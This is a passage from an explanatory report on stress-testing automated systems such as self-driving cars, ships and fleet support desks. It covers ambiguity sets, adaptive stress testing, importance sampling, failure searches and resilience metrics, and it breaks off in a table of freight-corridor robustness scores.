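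The rule's value depends on which losses it lists. A relay detects a fault and triggers the switches that isolate the damaged equipment. If the relay has no backup and fails to act, a fault on one line can spread. Le and Kidney, in *TPL-001-5.1 P5 Contingencies and Auditor Expectations*, cite a 2009 warning that single points of failure had caused three significant disturbances in five years. The standard now covers a fault combined with the failure of such a relay. CAISO's *Contingency Category Comparison* shows that it also covers the loss of circuits that share a tower, a shared cause of failure that planners can identify in advance. A storm that brings down ten separate lines causes a much larger loss than the loss of two elements.

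Fleet operators could borrow the N-1-1 rule. Suppose the desk loses an office with 10 of its 20 assistants. It can still answer 20 requests a minute, which is enough for the ordinary demand of 8. Then a blackout makes each car need help once per 20 driving minutes. All 800 cars would send 40 requests a minute and overload the desk, but if the operator had already withdrawn 500 cars, the other 300 would send only 15. The test therefore has to specify how much time passes between the loss of the office and the blackout. If withdrawing the cars takes two hours and the blackout comes after 30 minutes, the operator cannot count on having withdrawn all 500 in time.

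### The worst case in an ambiguity set

Scenarios and contingency lists contain separate cases. An ambiguity set contains every distribution near the nominal one, P0, that a test treats as credible, including all the mixtures in between. For a decision rule θ, the worst-case average cost is

max E[C(θ, x)], with x drawn from P,

where the maximum covers all distributions P in the ambiguity set. If the set contains only P0, this is the average that held-out evaluation estimates.

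A stress test keeps θ fixed and searches for the worst P. Distributionally robust optimisation, which Dai and colleagues recommend for design, also searches for the θ that minimises this maximum.

Testers need a measure of difference between distributions to decide which distributions count as near P0. The ambiguity set is then a ball around P0, and its radius sets the severity of the test.

#### Divergence balls

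A divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P, P0) = Σ p ln(p / p0),

where the sum covers all outcomes, and p and p0 are an outcome's probabilities under P and P0.

Suppose a system fails in 1% of ordinary cases. With only two outcomes, failure and success, the worst-case failure rate f is the largest value that satisfies

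f ln(f / 0.01) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f) / 0.99) ≤ r,

where r is the radius. At f = 8%, the two terms are about 0.166 and −0.067, which add up to 0.099. A radius of 0.1 therefore gives a worst-case rate of about 8%.

| Radius | Worst-case failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 2.7% |
| 0.05 | 5.5% |
| 0.1 | 8.0% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 4.6 | 100% |

Even a radius of 0.01 nearly triples the failure rate, and at about 4.6 the worst case is that the system always fails.

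However large its radius, a Kullback–Leibler ball around past data allows no probability for events missing from the data. If an outcome has probability zero in P0, giving it any probability makes the divergence infinite. If the records contain no citywide blackout, testers have to add one separately, for instance as a common shock.

A few other divergences, such as Burg entropy, do allow unseen events. But Gao and Kleywegt (2016) point out in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* that the probability Burg entropy can move to an event depends only on the radius, not on how extreme the event is.

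#### Wasserstein balls

In its simplest form, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose an operator has records of 100 evenings. Requests peaked at 35 a minute on the busiest evening and 30 on the next busiest, and the desk's limit is 40. Raising the busiest evening's peak from 35 to 40 moves a hundredth of the probability by 5, an average distance of 0.05. A Wasserstein ball with that radius therefore includes a distribution in which one evening in 100 reaches the limit, although none did in the records. A radius of 0.15 is enough to move the next busiest evening to 40 as well.

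The same radius of 0.05 also allows a 0.1% chance of 85 requests a minute. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) notes that any positive radius allows some probability for any event at a finite distance. The maximum probability is lower for more distant events. If the possible conditions have limits, a large enough radius allows a worst case in which the single most harmful condition has all the probability.

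Gao and Kleywegt use a photograph to illustrate the difference between Kullback–Leibler divergence and Wasserstein distance. A poor camera records a low-contrast version of a scene, and the test should allow for the true image but not for one that is almost black. The dark image is closer to the recorded one in Kullback–Leibler divergence (2.33) than the true image is (5.05), so any ball around the recorded image that includes the true image also includes the dark one. This happens because the divergence compares how often each shade of grey occurs but doesn't account for how similar the shades are. The true image is closer in Wasserstein distance, at 30.7 against 84.0 for the dark image.

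That advantage depends on having a sensible way to measure the distance between conditions. Requests per minute have an obvious scale, but nobody can say how many extra requests equal 10 metres of lost visibility. If the tester's measure treats fog as a small change from normal conditions, the worst case will consist mostly of fog.

### Generating worst cases

A list of 100 evenings is easy to alter by hand, but a scenario for a whole city may contain thousands of linked numbers. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, train a neural network to alter recorded cases. Each case x moves to a new position T(x), chosen to maximise the average of

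C(θ, T(x)) − |T(x) − x|² / (2γ).

The method shifts each case to increase harm, subject to a penalty for moving it further from its original value. A larger γ reduces the penalty and makes the stress test more severe. If harm is measured by the number of requests and γ is 5, every case gains 5 requests, so peaks of 10, 20 and 30 become 15, 25 and 35. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) works through a similar example. If harm doesn't rise at a constant rate with requests, cases can move by different amounts.

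Once trained, the network can also alter cases it has not seen before. Cheng and colleagues tried it on simulated points and two standard sets of small images, where it changed handwritten digits until they began to resemble other digits. The examples show that the method can find harmful changes, but a tester would still have to check that an altered 4 has not become a 9. The experiments did not include vehicles or supply chains. Yao Xie worked on both this study and *Assured Autonomy*, which recommends the method, so its recommendation is not independent.

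Other methods limit the worst case differently. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) uses a generative model to define the ambiguity set, which keeps the worst case consistent with the nominal data. But if that model was trained only on data from ordinary days, the set may exclude a real crisis as implausible. For driving, *DRO-EDL-MPC* (2025) bases the set on the perception model's uncertainty about each obstacle. If a misaligned lidar leaves the model confident but wrong, this set could be too small.

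#### Keeping scenarios possible

A search for harm will exploit impossible scenarios if the tester allows them, such as 900 stopped cars in a fleet of 800. Dai and colleagues write each physical limit as a function h(x) that must not exceed zero, and require

P(h(x) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the share of generated scenarios that may break the limit. For the number of stopped cars, h(x) is that number minus 800. In their supply-chain example, demand cannot be negative and a plant cannot ship more goods than it has. Limits like these should hold in every scenario, so ε should be zero.

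Testers need to separate physical limits, such as the fact that a car cannot be in two places at once, from patterns in past data, such as two mobile networks never having failed together. If the scenario generator treats that pattern as a constraint, it will exclude the joint failure, which is the most important case to test.

### The six-step protocol

Dai and colleagues combine these choices in a six-step protocol, which they describe in one sentence. For the support desk, it might look like this:

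1. **Define what must always hold and how to measure losses.** Every car must be able to leave live traffic within ten minutes, and the loss is the number of minutes that cars block a lane.
2. **Identify credible kinds of change.** These might be blackouts, crowds and staff shortages.
3. **Choose the form of the ambiguity set.** A divergence ball can make recorded conditions more frequent, while a Wasserstein ball can raise demand beyond the record.
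4. **Set its size from past periods of stress.** The operator measures how far conditions in those periods differed from ordinary ones.
5. **Balance caution against ordinary performance.** Ten more assistants would cost money every day and might be needed on only a few evenings a year.
6. **Tie the result to action in operation.** If blocked-lane time exceeds the calculated worst case, the operator stops sending out cars.

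The last step makes a wrong radius less dangerous, because exceeding the worst case shows that conditions have left the range the test covered. This helps only if the operator can still act by then, so an earlier warning, such as a rapid rise in requests, is also useful.

### Is the radius arbitrary?

Being able to choose the radius is a strength of the worst-case method, but it also makes the method easy to criticize. A company can choose a small radius to make its system look safe, and an opponent can choose one large enough to argue that no system should operate. In the table above, the choice of radius can produce almost any failure rate from 1% to 100%.

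One way to set the radius, r, is to base it on the amount of data. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) gives a rule that, for pass-or-fail results and 95% confidence, sets r at about 3.84 / (2n), where n is the number of cases. With 1,000 cases and a failure rate of 1%, r is about 0.002 and the worst-case failure rate is about 1.7%. With 100,000 cases and the same failure rate, the worst-case rate is 1.06%. This radius covers the error from having limited data but not a change in conditions, so another year of data from quiet days would shrink it without making a blackout any less likely.

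Dai and colleagues instead suggest calibrating tests on past stress and reporting nominal and worst-case results together. A hypothetical example shows how far this answers the objection. Program A fails in 0.5% of cases in clear weather, 4% in heavy rain and 33% during network outages, while Program B fails in 0.8%, 4% and 10%. The worst month on record had more rain and outages than usual.

| Mix of conditions | Clear | Rain | Outage | A fails | B fails |
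|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 5% | 1% | 1.00% | 1.05% |
| Worst month on record | 80% | 15% | 5% | 2.65% | 1.74% |
| Worst mix for A at the same divergence | 85.5% | 5.8% | 8.7% | 3.53% | – |
| Worst mix for B at the same divergence | 82.7% | 9.4% | 7.9% | – | 1.82% |

The tester can use the divergence between the ordinary mix and the worst month, 0.116, as the radius. The worst mix for A is more harmful than the real month because it concentrates on outages, A's main weakness. In the earlier calculation with only two outcomes, the same radius would give a failure rate of nearly 9%, because failures could also become more common within each kind of condition. A radius is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also states what may change.

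A has a slightly better held-out score, but B has the lower worst-case rate at every radius above about 0.0003. People who disagree about whether the radius should be 0.05 or 0.2 can therefore still agree to choose B. The joint report also shows that choosing B means about 5 more failures per 10,000 ordinary cases, but about 170 fewer in the worst case at the calibrated radius. Seeing both figures makes indecision less likely, because readers can weigh the added failures against those avoided.

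The exact radius matters more when the ranking of two programs changes within the credible range, or when a single program needs a pass mark. In these cases, testers should calibrate on several past crises and publish the result for each radius. They should choose the crises before seeing the results, so that nobody can leave out an inconvenient one.

Calibration is less effective at preventing false comfort. A citywide blackout is not among the three conditions in the example, so no choice of radius will include it, and a young company may have no bad month to calibrate on. The test therefore also needs scenarios from outside the company's records, such as crises at other operators and scenarios found by working backwards from a failure.

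## Searching for likely failures and dangerous combinations

Once testers have decided which conditions are credible, they have to find the ones in which the system fails. They can't test every possibility. A lidar that scans 20 times a second produces 1,200 scans a minute, any of which can contain an error, and other road users can act unexpectedly at any moment.

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. A method that does one of these well may be of little use for the others.

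### Why random simulation is slow

Monte Carlo simulation draws disturbances at random with their ordinary probabilities, runs the simulator many times and counts the failures. With N runs and a true failure probability f, the standard error of the estimate, as a share of f, is

√((1 − f) / (N × f)).

If f is 1 in 100,000, reducing this error to 10% takes about 10 million runs. These runs would contain about 100 failures, give or take 10, and nearly all the computing time would go to simulating trips without a failure.

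In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) took just over 26 hours to run 2,000 simulations of a self-driving truck, or about 47 seconds each. At that speed, 10 million runs would take 15 years on one machine. A thousand machines could finish in under a week, but testers would have to repeat the work for every new software version and every kind of scenario.

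### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, to find the disturbances that cause a failure. It originated in aviation. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, software the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to tell pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other, according to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020).

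The method needs a simulator, the system under test, a disturbance model and a learning agent. The disturbance model gives the probability of everything that chance can change, such as wind, sensor noise or another pilot's response. A search then works as follows:

1. The simulator starts from a fixed situation, such as two aircraft on converging paths.
2. At each time step the agent picks a disturbance, the system reacts, and the simulator calculates what happens next.
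3. The agent receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability as its reward. This is close to zero for a likely disturbance and strongly negative for an unlikely one.
4. If the run ends in a failure, the agent receives a bonus. If it ends without one, the agent pays a penalty equal to the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failure.
5. The agent updates its estimates of which choices pay off and starts again.

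If xₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ is the state of the simulation, the agent tries to maximise

log p(x₁ | s₁) + log p(x₂ | s₂) + … + log p(x_T | s_T),

subject to the run ending in a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the best possible result is the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail.

For example, suppose at each step a car's camera has a 10% chance of missing a pedestrian, and the pedestrian has a 1% chance of sprinting. The car hits the pedestrian after three misses in a row, or after one miss and two sprints. The three misses have a probability of 0.001 and a score of −6.9. The miss with two sprints has a probability of 0.00001 and a score of −11.5, so the agent learns to prefer the three misses.

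The search would be too easy if it ignored how likely events are. Lee and colleagues point out that a simulated driver can nearly always cause a crash by swerving into the car's lane at the last moment, which reveals little about the car.

#### Searching without seeing inside

Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state they could not access, so their agent chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing disturbances directly. The same seeds always produce the same run. The agent can therefore return to a promising moment by replaying the seeds that led there, and engineers can reproduce a failure exactly.

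The agent picks seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching record of the choices it has tried. When it returns to a point in the tree, it usually takes the known seed with the highest value of

Q + c × √(log N / n),

where Q is the estimated total reward after choosing that seed, N is the number of visits to this point, n is the number of times the agent has chosen the seed here, and c sets how much it explores. The second term is large for seeds it has rarely tried, which keeps the search from settling too early on the first failure it finds. From time to time the agent also adds a new seed.

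Lee and colleagues also describe a version that runs two systems in parallel and looks for likely disturbances that make one fail but not the other. They used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was meant to replace. Comparing old and new software in the same way could show whether an update has introduced a failure.

A search for the most likely failure sequence can miss the most common kind of failure. One sequence might have a probability of 1 in a million, while 10,000 variations on another failure each have a probability of 1 in 10 million. Together the variations would occur about once in 1,000 runs, but the search would report the single sequence.

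#### Rain on a lidar

*How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method to lidar perception. The agent tries to make the system misperceive traffic instead of causing a crash. The weather software can simulate rain, fog and snow by removing lidar points, adding errors to distances and creating false reflections, but the experiments covered only rain.

The experiments used 123 clear-weather scenes from nuScenes, each 20 seconds long. A chain of programs detected vehicles in the altered scans, tracked them and predicted their paths. A tracking failure meant losing a vehicle or misplacing it by more than 2 metres. A prediction failure meant that the system's five most confident predictions all ended more than 15 metres from the vehicle's real position.

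| Search | Scenes with a failure: adaptive stress testing | Scenes with a failure: random search |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain (20–40 mm an hour) | 51.2% | 25.1% |
| Lighter rain (5–15 mm an hour) | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| Lighter rain, prediction failures only | 29.3% | 21.9% |

These are the shares of scenes in which a search found a failure within 2,000 attempts, so they do not mean that the lidar system fails half the time in heavy rain. The comparison also slightly favours adaptive stress testing, because it took 90 minutes per scene and random search took 60.

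A third method, which deletes the points that most affect the detector's output, found failures in 69.1% of scenes. But it removed about 8% of the points on the affected vehicle, compared with 0.04% for adaptive stress testing in heavy rain. Its failures were therefore easier to cause and less likely to happen on a road.

In one scene, simulated rain made a car that was accelerating straight ahead appear to turn into the test vehicle's lane. Delecki and colleagues suggest this could make the vehicle brake hard for no reason. Their test replays recorded scans, so it cannot show whether the vehicle would brake.

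### Importance sampling

Adaptive stress testing produces examples of failure, but the share of its runs that fail says nothing about how often the system will fail in use. Importance sampling can estimate that rate. Testers draw disturbances from a proposal q, a distribution under which failures are common, and then correct for having done so. The estimated failure probability is

(1/N) × Σ F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from q.

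F is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise, and p(xᵢ) is the ordinary probability of the disturbances in that run. If the proposal distribution makes a failure 50,000 times as likely as it really is, each occurrence of that failure is weighted by 1/50,000.

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if its camera misses them in five successive images, and it misses each image independently with a probability of 10%. The collision probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Testers raise the chance of missing an image to 87%, so that all five misses occur in about half the runs. Each collision then has a weight of

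(0.1 / 0.87)⁵ ≈ 0.00002.

About 50 of 100 runs end in a collision. Weighting each collision by 0.00002 gives an estimated collision probability of 50 × 0.00002 / 100, or 1 in 100,000. The number of collisions varies by about 5 between sets of 100 runs, so the error is about 10%. Random sampling would need 10 million runs for the same precision.

This is an ideal case, because the testers knew exactly what causes the failure and every collision had the same weight. In a long scenario, small changes to the probability at each step multiply into very unequal weights, so a few runs can dominate the estimate.

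#### A precise estimate that is wrong

Now suppose the car also hits cyclists who swerve suddenly, which happens once in 25,000 runs and raises the true collision probability to about 5 in 100,000. The proposal changes only the camera, so a test of 100 runs has a 99.6% chance of containing no collision with a cyclist. In that case, the estimate would still be about 1 in 100,000, with a reported error of 10%.

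The usual warning sign, a few runs with enormous weights, would also be absent because all the observed collisions have equal weights. The formula is correct on average only because an extremely rare test would give a huge overestimate.

Testers can reduce this risk by using several proposal distributions, each aimed at a different kind of failure. They can choose these failures using adaptive stress testing, past incidents and engineers' lists of hazards. The estimate will still omit any failure that nobody has thought of and no search has found.

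#### Splitting and diffusion models

Splitting divides a rare failure into stages that are each fairly common. In a collision test, the stages might be coming within 20 metres of another car, then 10, 5 and 2, and finally hitting it. Testers copy the runs that reach one stage and continue each copy with new random disturbances. If one run in ten reaches the first stage, and one in ten of the runs continued from each stage reaches the next, the collision probability is 1 in 100,000. In the ideal case, 4,500 runs per stage, or 22,500 in all, reduce the error in this estimate to about 10%.

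Splitting requires no proposal distribution, but testers have to choose a measure of progress towards failure. Distance works poorly as that measure for a car that drives normally until a software crash makes it swerve, because testers can't tell from the distances before the crash which runs to copy.

A diffusion-based sampler instead learns to generate dangerous disturbances. It uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into new examples that resemble its training data. In Warner and colleagues' version, the model generates sequences of sensor errors. The testers simulate these, keep the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, and train the model on them. Repeating this shifts the samples towards collisions. The method aims to produce many kinds of failure in proportion to their probability, whereas adaptive stress testing looks for the single most likely one.

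### Finding collisions with a commercial truck

Most earlier experiments used simple driving programs, which fail easily. Warner and colleagues tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck, with support from its developer, Torc Robotics. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck while the search added errors to that vehicle's perceived position. The standard deviation of the errors along the road was 1 metre plus 2% of the distance to the vehicle, or 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres.

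| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors in runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0 | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampler | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Both search methods first used 1,000 runs for training. Random simulation found no collisions, which is weak evidence of safety. If the true collision rate were 1 in 10,000 runs, 2,000 random runs would still have an 82% chance of producing no collisions.

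The sensor errors in the diffusion-based sampler's collisions were far more likely than those in adaptive stress testing's, although the sampler looks much worse in the third column. The log-probabilities also depend on how long each run lasts, so they allow only a rough comparison. Adaptive stress testing reached its high collision rate partly because Warner and colleagues set a large penalty for runs without a collision. In shorter trials, raising one part of this penalty from 500 to 10,000 increased the collision rate from 45% to 96%, while the average log-probability fell from −2,465 to −5,360. The collision rate of a search therefore depends partly on the testers' choices, and a safety report should not present it as a property of the truck.

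Adaptive stress testing also suffered from mode collapse, meaning it kept finding variations of one failure, so it is a poor way to list all of a system's weaknesses. It is still a quick way to show that a weakness exists, at about 2 cents of computing per collision, compared with 52 cents for the diffusion-based sampler.

Four of the nine collisions that the diffusion-based sampler found in its evaluation runs may not reveal a fault in the planner, because the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid them. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

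They then used principal component analysis, which summarises many related measurements with a few numbers, to look for patterns in 300 collisions found by adaptive stress testing. The collisions fell into three groups. The average error pattern from each group caused collisions again when they replayed it in the same and similar scenarios. Engineers could use these patterns as regression tests, but a repaired planner that passes might only have learned to cope with those particular errors.

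### Ships that set a trap

Sitorus and colleagues used a learning agent to steer two simulated ships towards a third, which had to avoid them. The models of the third ship's engine, rudder, autopilot and avoidance system exchanged only inputs and outputs, as they might if different companies had built them and wanted to keep their designs secret.

The agent could give each attacking ship up to five new waypoints, with turns of no more than 30 degrees, and lost reward for abrupt course changes. The avoidance system was deliberately simple and could respond to only one ship at a time, by halving the throttle and turning to starboard.

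Sitorus and colleagues trained three kinds of agent on 100 traffic situations, five times each. Each training run usually took more than five days.

| Agent | Average share of situations ending in a collision | Range over five training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent PPO, which remembers earlier observations | 66.8% | 64–69% |
| PPO, which sees only the present | 65.2% | 58–71% |
| Soft actor-critic | 51.8% | 43–57% |

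The paper argues that memory helps when part of the system is hidden. The first two agents differed by 1.6 percentage points, which is small compared with the variation between training runs, so the evidence for a higher collision rate is weak. The agent with memory was more consistent, however. Both the training and the scoring used the same situations, so it is unclear how well the agents would do in new traffic.

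Soft actor-critic, the weakest agent on average, sometimes found a failure that the others missed. In one situation the avoiding ship was much faster than its attackers, and only soft actor-critic caused a collision, by taking a wide angle and then turning sharply. In some other situations no agent succeeded, and for two of these Sitorus and colleagues explain that the attackers were too slow, too far away or on unsuitable courses. Without such an explanation, a tester cannot tell whether the situation was safe or the search was inadequate.

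When the researchers changed the avoidance system to turn to port instead of starboard, the trained agent's collision rate fell from 68% to 19%. The agent had learned to exploit a starboard turn, so the drop did not show that the new version was safer. After further training with both versions, the agent caused collisions in 55% of situations with either one. Testers should therefore retrain the agent after every change to the system before they compare results.

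### Screening out unfair crashes

An agent that receives a reward for collisions may simply drive into the system under test. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, deal with this by checking whether the other car left enough room when it began its manoeuvre. For a car that cuts in or brakes ahead, the required distance in metres is

(v_f² − v_l²) / (2a) + 0.2 × v_f + 5,

where v_f is the speed of the following car, v_l is the speed of the car ahead, both in metres per second, and a is their maximum braking, which Humeniuk and colleagues set at 5 metres per second squared. The middle term allows a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. If the tested car is travelling at 25 metres per second and another cuts in at 20, the required distance is 32.5 metres. Dynasto counts a crash after a cut-in at 40 metres as a valid failure and discards one after a cut-in at 20.

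Dynasto first uses a learning agent to find manoeuvres that cause valid failures. A genetic algorithm then replays those manoeuvres from different starting positions, lanes and speeds, keeps the starting conditions that work best, and combines and alters them to make new ones. The tested car reacts throughout.

Humeniuk and colleagues tested two learned driving programs on a simulated two-lane highway with one other car. They gave each method 4,000 test runs and repeated each experiment at least ten times. Dynasto found 60–70% more valid failures than the learning agent alone. After removing near-duplicates, they grouped about 200 failures per program into about 12 patterns, such as failing to brake for a slowing car or changing lanes into a car alongside.

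The search found clearly fewer failures when random starting conditions replaced the genetic algorithm, but once the failures were grouped into patterns, the difference in the number of patterns was not statistically significant. An engineer who wants to know what to repair may therefore gain little from the genetic algorithm.

The distance rule determines which car was at fault, but not whether the situation will occur. Real drivers do cut in too closely, and those crashes can hurt passengers. Testers should keep the discarded crashes in a separate list and check whether earlier braking could have made them less severe. The simulator was two-dimensional and had only two vehicles, so the results do not show how well the method works in dense traffic.

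### Covering combinations

Testers can use the searches above to look for failures within one kind of scenario, but they also have to decide which stressors to combine. Four stressors at three levels each give 3⁴ = 81 cases, and ten give 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

A pairwise design is a small set of cases that includes every combination of levels for any two stressors. For four stressors at three levels, nine cases are enough:

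| Case | Ride requests | Mobile network | Weather | Adoption share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | Working | Clear | 1% |
| 2 | Normal | Slow | Rain | 25% |
| 3 | Normal | Down | Fog | 75% |
| 4 | Double | Working | Rain | 75% |
| 5 | Double | Slow | Fog | 1% |
| 6 | Double | Down | Clear | 25% |
| 7 | Quadruple | Working | Fog | 25% |
| 8 | Quadruple | Slow | Clear | 75% |
| 9 | Quadruple | Down | Rain | 1% |

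No smaller set would work, because any two stressors have nine combinations of levels and each case covers only one of them. Changing one stressor at a time from normal would also take nine cases, including the normal one, but would never test two stresses together.

The design can still miss a failure that needs three stressors at once. Case 9 combines quadruple demand with a failed network, case 7 combines quadruple demand with fog, and case 3 combines a failed network with fog, but no case has all three. The nine cases cover 36 of the 108 possible combinations of levels for three stressors, and covering all of them takes 27 cases.

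Testers can begin with the nine cases and add any combinations of three stressors that they have reason to think are dangerous. If case 9 fails, they can return one stressor at a time to normal to find out which ones contribute to the failure.

Stressors such as visibility vary continuously, so testing each at only three levels can miss a narrow range in which the system fails. Sitorus and colleagues mention Latin hypercube sampling as one alternative. With 100 runs, it divides each stressor's range into 100 slices and uses every slice once. This tests more levels of each stressor but doesn't guarantee that every pair is covered.

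These designs don't specify the order or timing of the stresses, though both can change the outcome, as in the N-1-1 test for power grids. Testers can therefore fix the stress levels in a test case and use adaptive stress testing to search over the timing.

### Joint failures need a joint model

A search for likely failures depends on the probabilities in its disturbance model. If the model treats faults as independent, most joint failures look practically impossible.

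Suppose each of ten cars has a 0.1% chance of losing its connection in a given hour. If the faults are independent, all ten lose it with probability 10⁻³⁰, a score of −69. Another failure needs four unrelated faults, each with a 0.1% chance, so its probability is 10⁻¹² and its score is −28, and the search reports it instead. But if a tenth of the lost connections come from an outage that affects every car, all ten lose their connections together with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, a score of −9. That makes the outage 100 million times as likely as the failure the search reported.

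The same problem arises over time. Lee et al. and Delecki et al. assume that disturbances at different steps are independent, and the truck study adds up the logarithms of its sensor errors in the same way. But a lidar that has rotated on its mount makes the same error in every scan. If that error is two standard deviations and lasts for 100 steps, an independent normal model lowers the score by 2 at each step, or 200 in total. A model that draws the error once and keeps it lowers the score by only 2.

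Testers can correct this by adding the common shocks described earlier to the disturbance model. For example, the agent might choose at one step whether a network outage begins, and the outage then becomes part of the simulation's state. Lee and colleagues' objective allows this because the probability of each disturbance can depend on the current state.

The probability of the shared cause may be very uncertain, particularly if that cause has never occurred. Testers can repeat the search with several probabilities and check whether the same failure remains the most likely.

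### When a search finds nothing

A search can find no failures because the system is safe, because the search stopped too soon, or because the disturbance model left out the cause of a failure. Lee and colleagues say that such methods generally cannot prove that a system has no failures. Formal verification can prove that a mathematical model of a system never breaks a given rule, but they note that for large systems, engineers often have to simplify the model or check only parts of it. The proof then applies only to the simplified model or the parts checked.

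Testers can check how well their search works by planting faults. They might make a copy of the driving software that ignores every second vehicle or brakes half a second late, and ask a separate team to run the search without knowing what was changed. A search that misses most of the planted faults gives little reassurance about the real software. A search that finds them all gives more, though faults that engineers invent may be easier to find than the ones they overlooked.

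## Reading the results of a stress test

A search for failures produces hundreds of runs to summarise, whether or not it finds any. A plain average has the same weakness as held-out evaluation, because a short collapse can disappear among many ordinary hours. Other measures keep the collapse visible, but each can be misleading in its own way.

### Measures that replace a single average

A degradation curve plots performance against the severity of a stressor. It shows whether performance declines gradually or stays normal up to some point and then collapses. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) plots such curves for more than 40 image classifiers, using an image generator to make 14 kinds of change in gradual steps, such as adding more and more snow to a scene. The ranking of the classifiers could change with the severity, so a test at a single severity may favour the wrong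 system.

They also define a failure point, the lowest severity at which a classifier gets an image wrong. For a classifier f, a correct label c and an image X(s) at severity s, this is

min { s : f(X(s)) ≠ c }.

At high severities, the generator sometimes destroys the object the classifier is supposed to recognise, such as a bird. Errors on those pictures do not show a weakness in the classifier. Dünkel and colleagues' filter caught 88% of such pictures in a hand-labelled set, but also discarded 12% of the good ones.

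For a service that runs over time, let Q(t) be the service delivered at time t as a share of the normal level. Testers can then report:

- worst performance, the lowest value that Q(t) reaches
- time to recover, from the end of the stressor until Q(t) is back at, say, 95% and stays there
- lost service, ∫ (1 − Q(t)) dt, from the start of the stressor until recovery
- hard-rule violations, the share of runs with at least one breach of a rule that good service elsewhere cannot excuse, such as blocking a fire engine.

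Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean loss in the worst fraction α of cases. With N equally likely runs, sorted from the largest loss to the smallest, it is

CVaR = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_k) / k, where k = αN.

Suppose that out of 1,000 runs, 950 block a lane for 1 minute, 40 for 10 minutes and 10 for 200 minutes. The mean is 3.35 minutes, while the mean of the worst 5% (the CVaR) is 48 minutes. If the ten worst blockages lasted 2,000 minutes instead of 200, the 98th percentile would still be 10 minutes, but the CVaR would rise to 408.

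CVaR is also linked to the ambiguity sets described earlier. At level α, it equals the worst average that can result from reweighting the cases, provided no case becomes more than 1/α times as common. A CVaR at 5% therefore allows for conditions in which the harmful cases are up to 20 times as frequent as usual.

### Two services with the same average

One delivery service runs at 90% of its normal level for ten hours. Another runs at 100% for eight hours and at 50% for two.

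| Measure over ten hours | Steady service | Interrupted service |
|---|---|---|
| Average performance | 90% | 90% |
| Lost service, in hours of normal service | 1 | 1 |
| Worst performance | 90% | 50% |
| Mean loss in the worst fifth of the time | 10% | 50% |
| Time below 95% | 10 hours | 2 hours |

Suppose each service falls short because it has too few working vehicles. Increasing the number of vehicles by one ninth brings the steady service up to 100%, but it raises the interrupted service only from 50% to about 56% during its two bad hours, so that service still loses 0.89 hours. The interrupted service gains more from a backup or a faster repair, since cutting the interruption to one hour would halve its loss. A faster repair doesn't help a service that is slightly short all day.

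Lost service measured over a fixed period does not distinguish the two, because it gives the same information as the average. It is more informative when testers keep measuring until service recovers, as in a load test.

### How a robustness score can exceed 1

Developers often reduce such results to one ratio, performance under stress divided by normal performance. *Simulating Cognitive Smart Freight Corridors with Agent-Based Models and Reinforcement Learning* (Martinez-Ferguson, Camur and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio to score a simulated motorway for electric lorries. The corridor had 1,500 lorries, 20 road segments and five charging stations, and each run covered a ten-hour shift.

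The study compared three set-ups. In the first, people drive all the lorries without any data connection. In the second, 70% of the lorries have driver assistance, and fixed rules form platoons, groups that drive close together to save energy. In the third, 70% drive themselves, a learned controller manages platoons and can open a priority lane, and learning agents set prices at the charging stations.

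Three hours into the shift, the researchers imposed one of four disruptions:

- an accident that took away 60% of one segment's capacity
- bad weather that hit each segment with a probability of 30% and took away 30% of its capacity
- the failure of one charging station
- a doubling of demand for the rest of the shift.

The controller had trained without any disruptions. They ran each condition five times.

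The paper defines its robustness score only as the ratio of disrupted to baseline performance. A formula that it does not state reproduces all twelve published scores to within about 0.01:

score = (throughput under stress / normal throughput) × (1 − relative increase in travel time),

with negative results set to zero. Throughput is the number of completed trips per hour, and each set-up's normal performance is its own performance without the disruption.

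| Disruption | Set-up | Throughput ratio | Increase in travel time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Manual | 0.79 | 13% | 0.69 |
| Accident | Assisted | 0.84 | 155% | 0.00 |
| Accident | Learned | 0.99 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Demand spike | Manual | 0.92 | 43% | 0.52 |
| Demand spike | Assisted | 1.14 | 39% | 0.70 |
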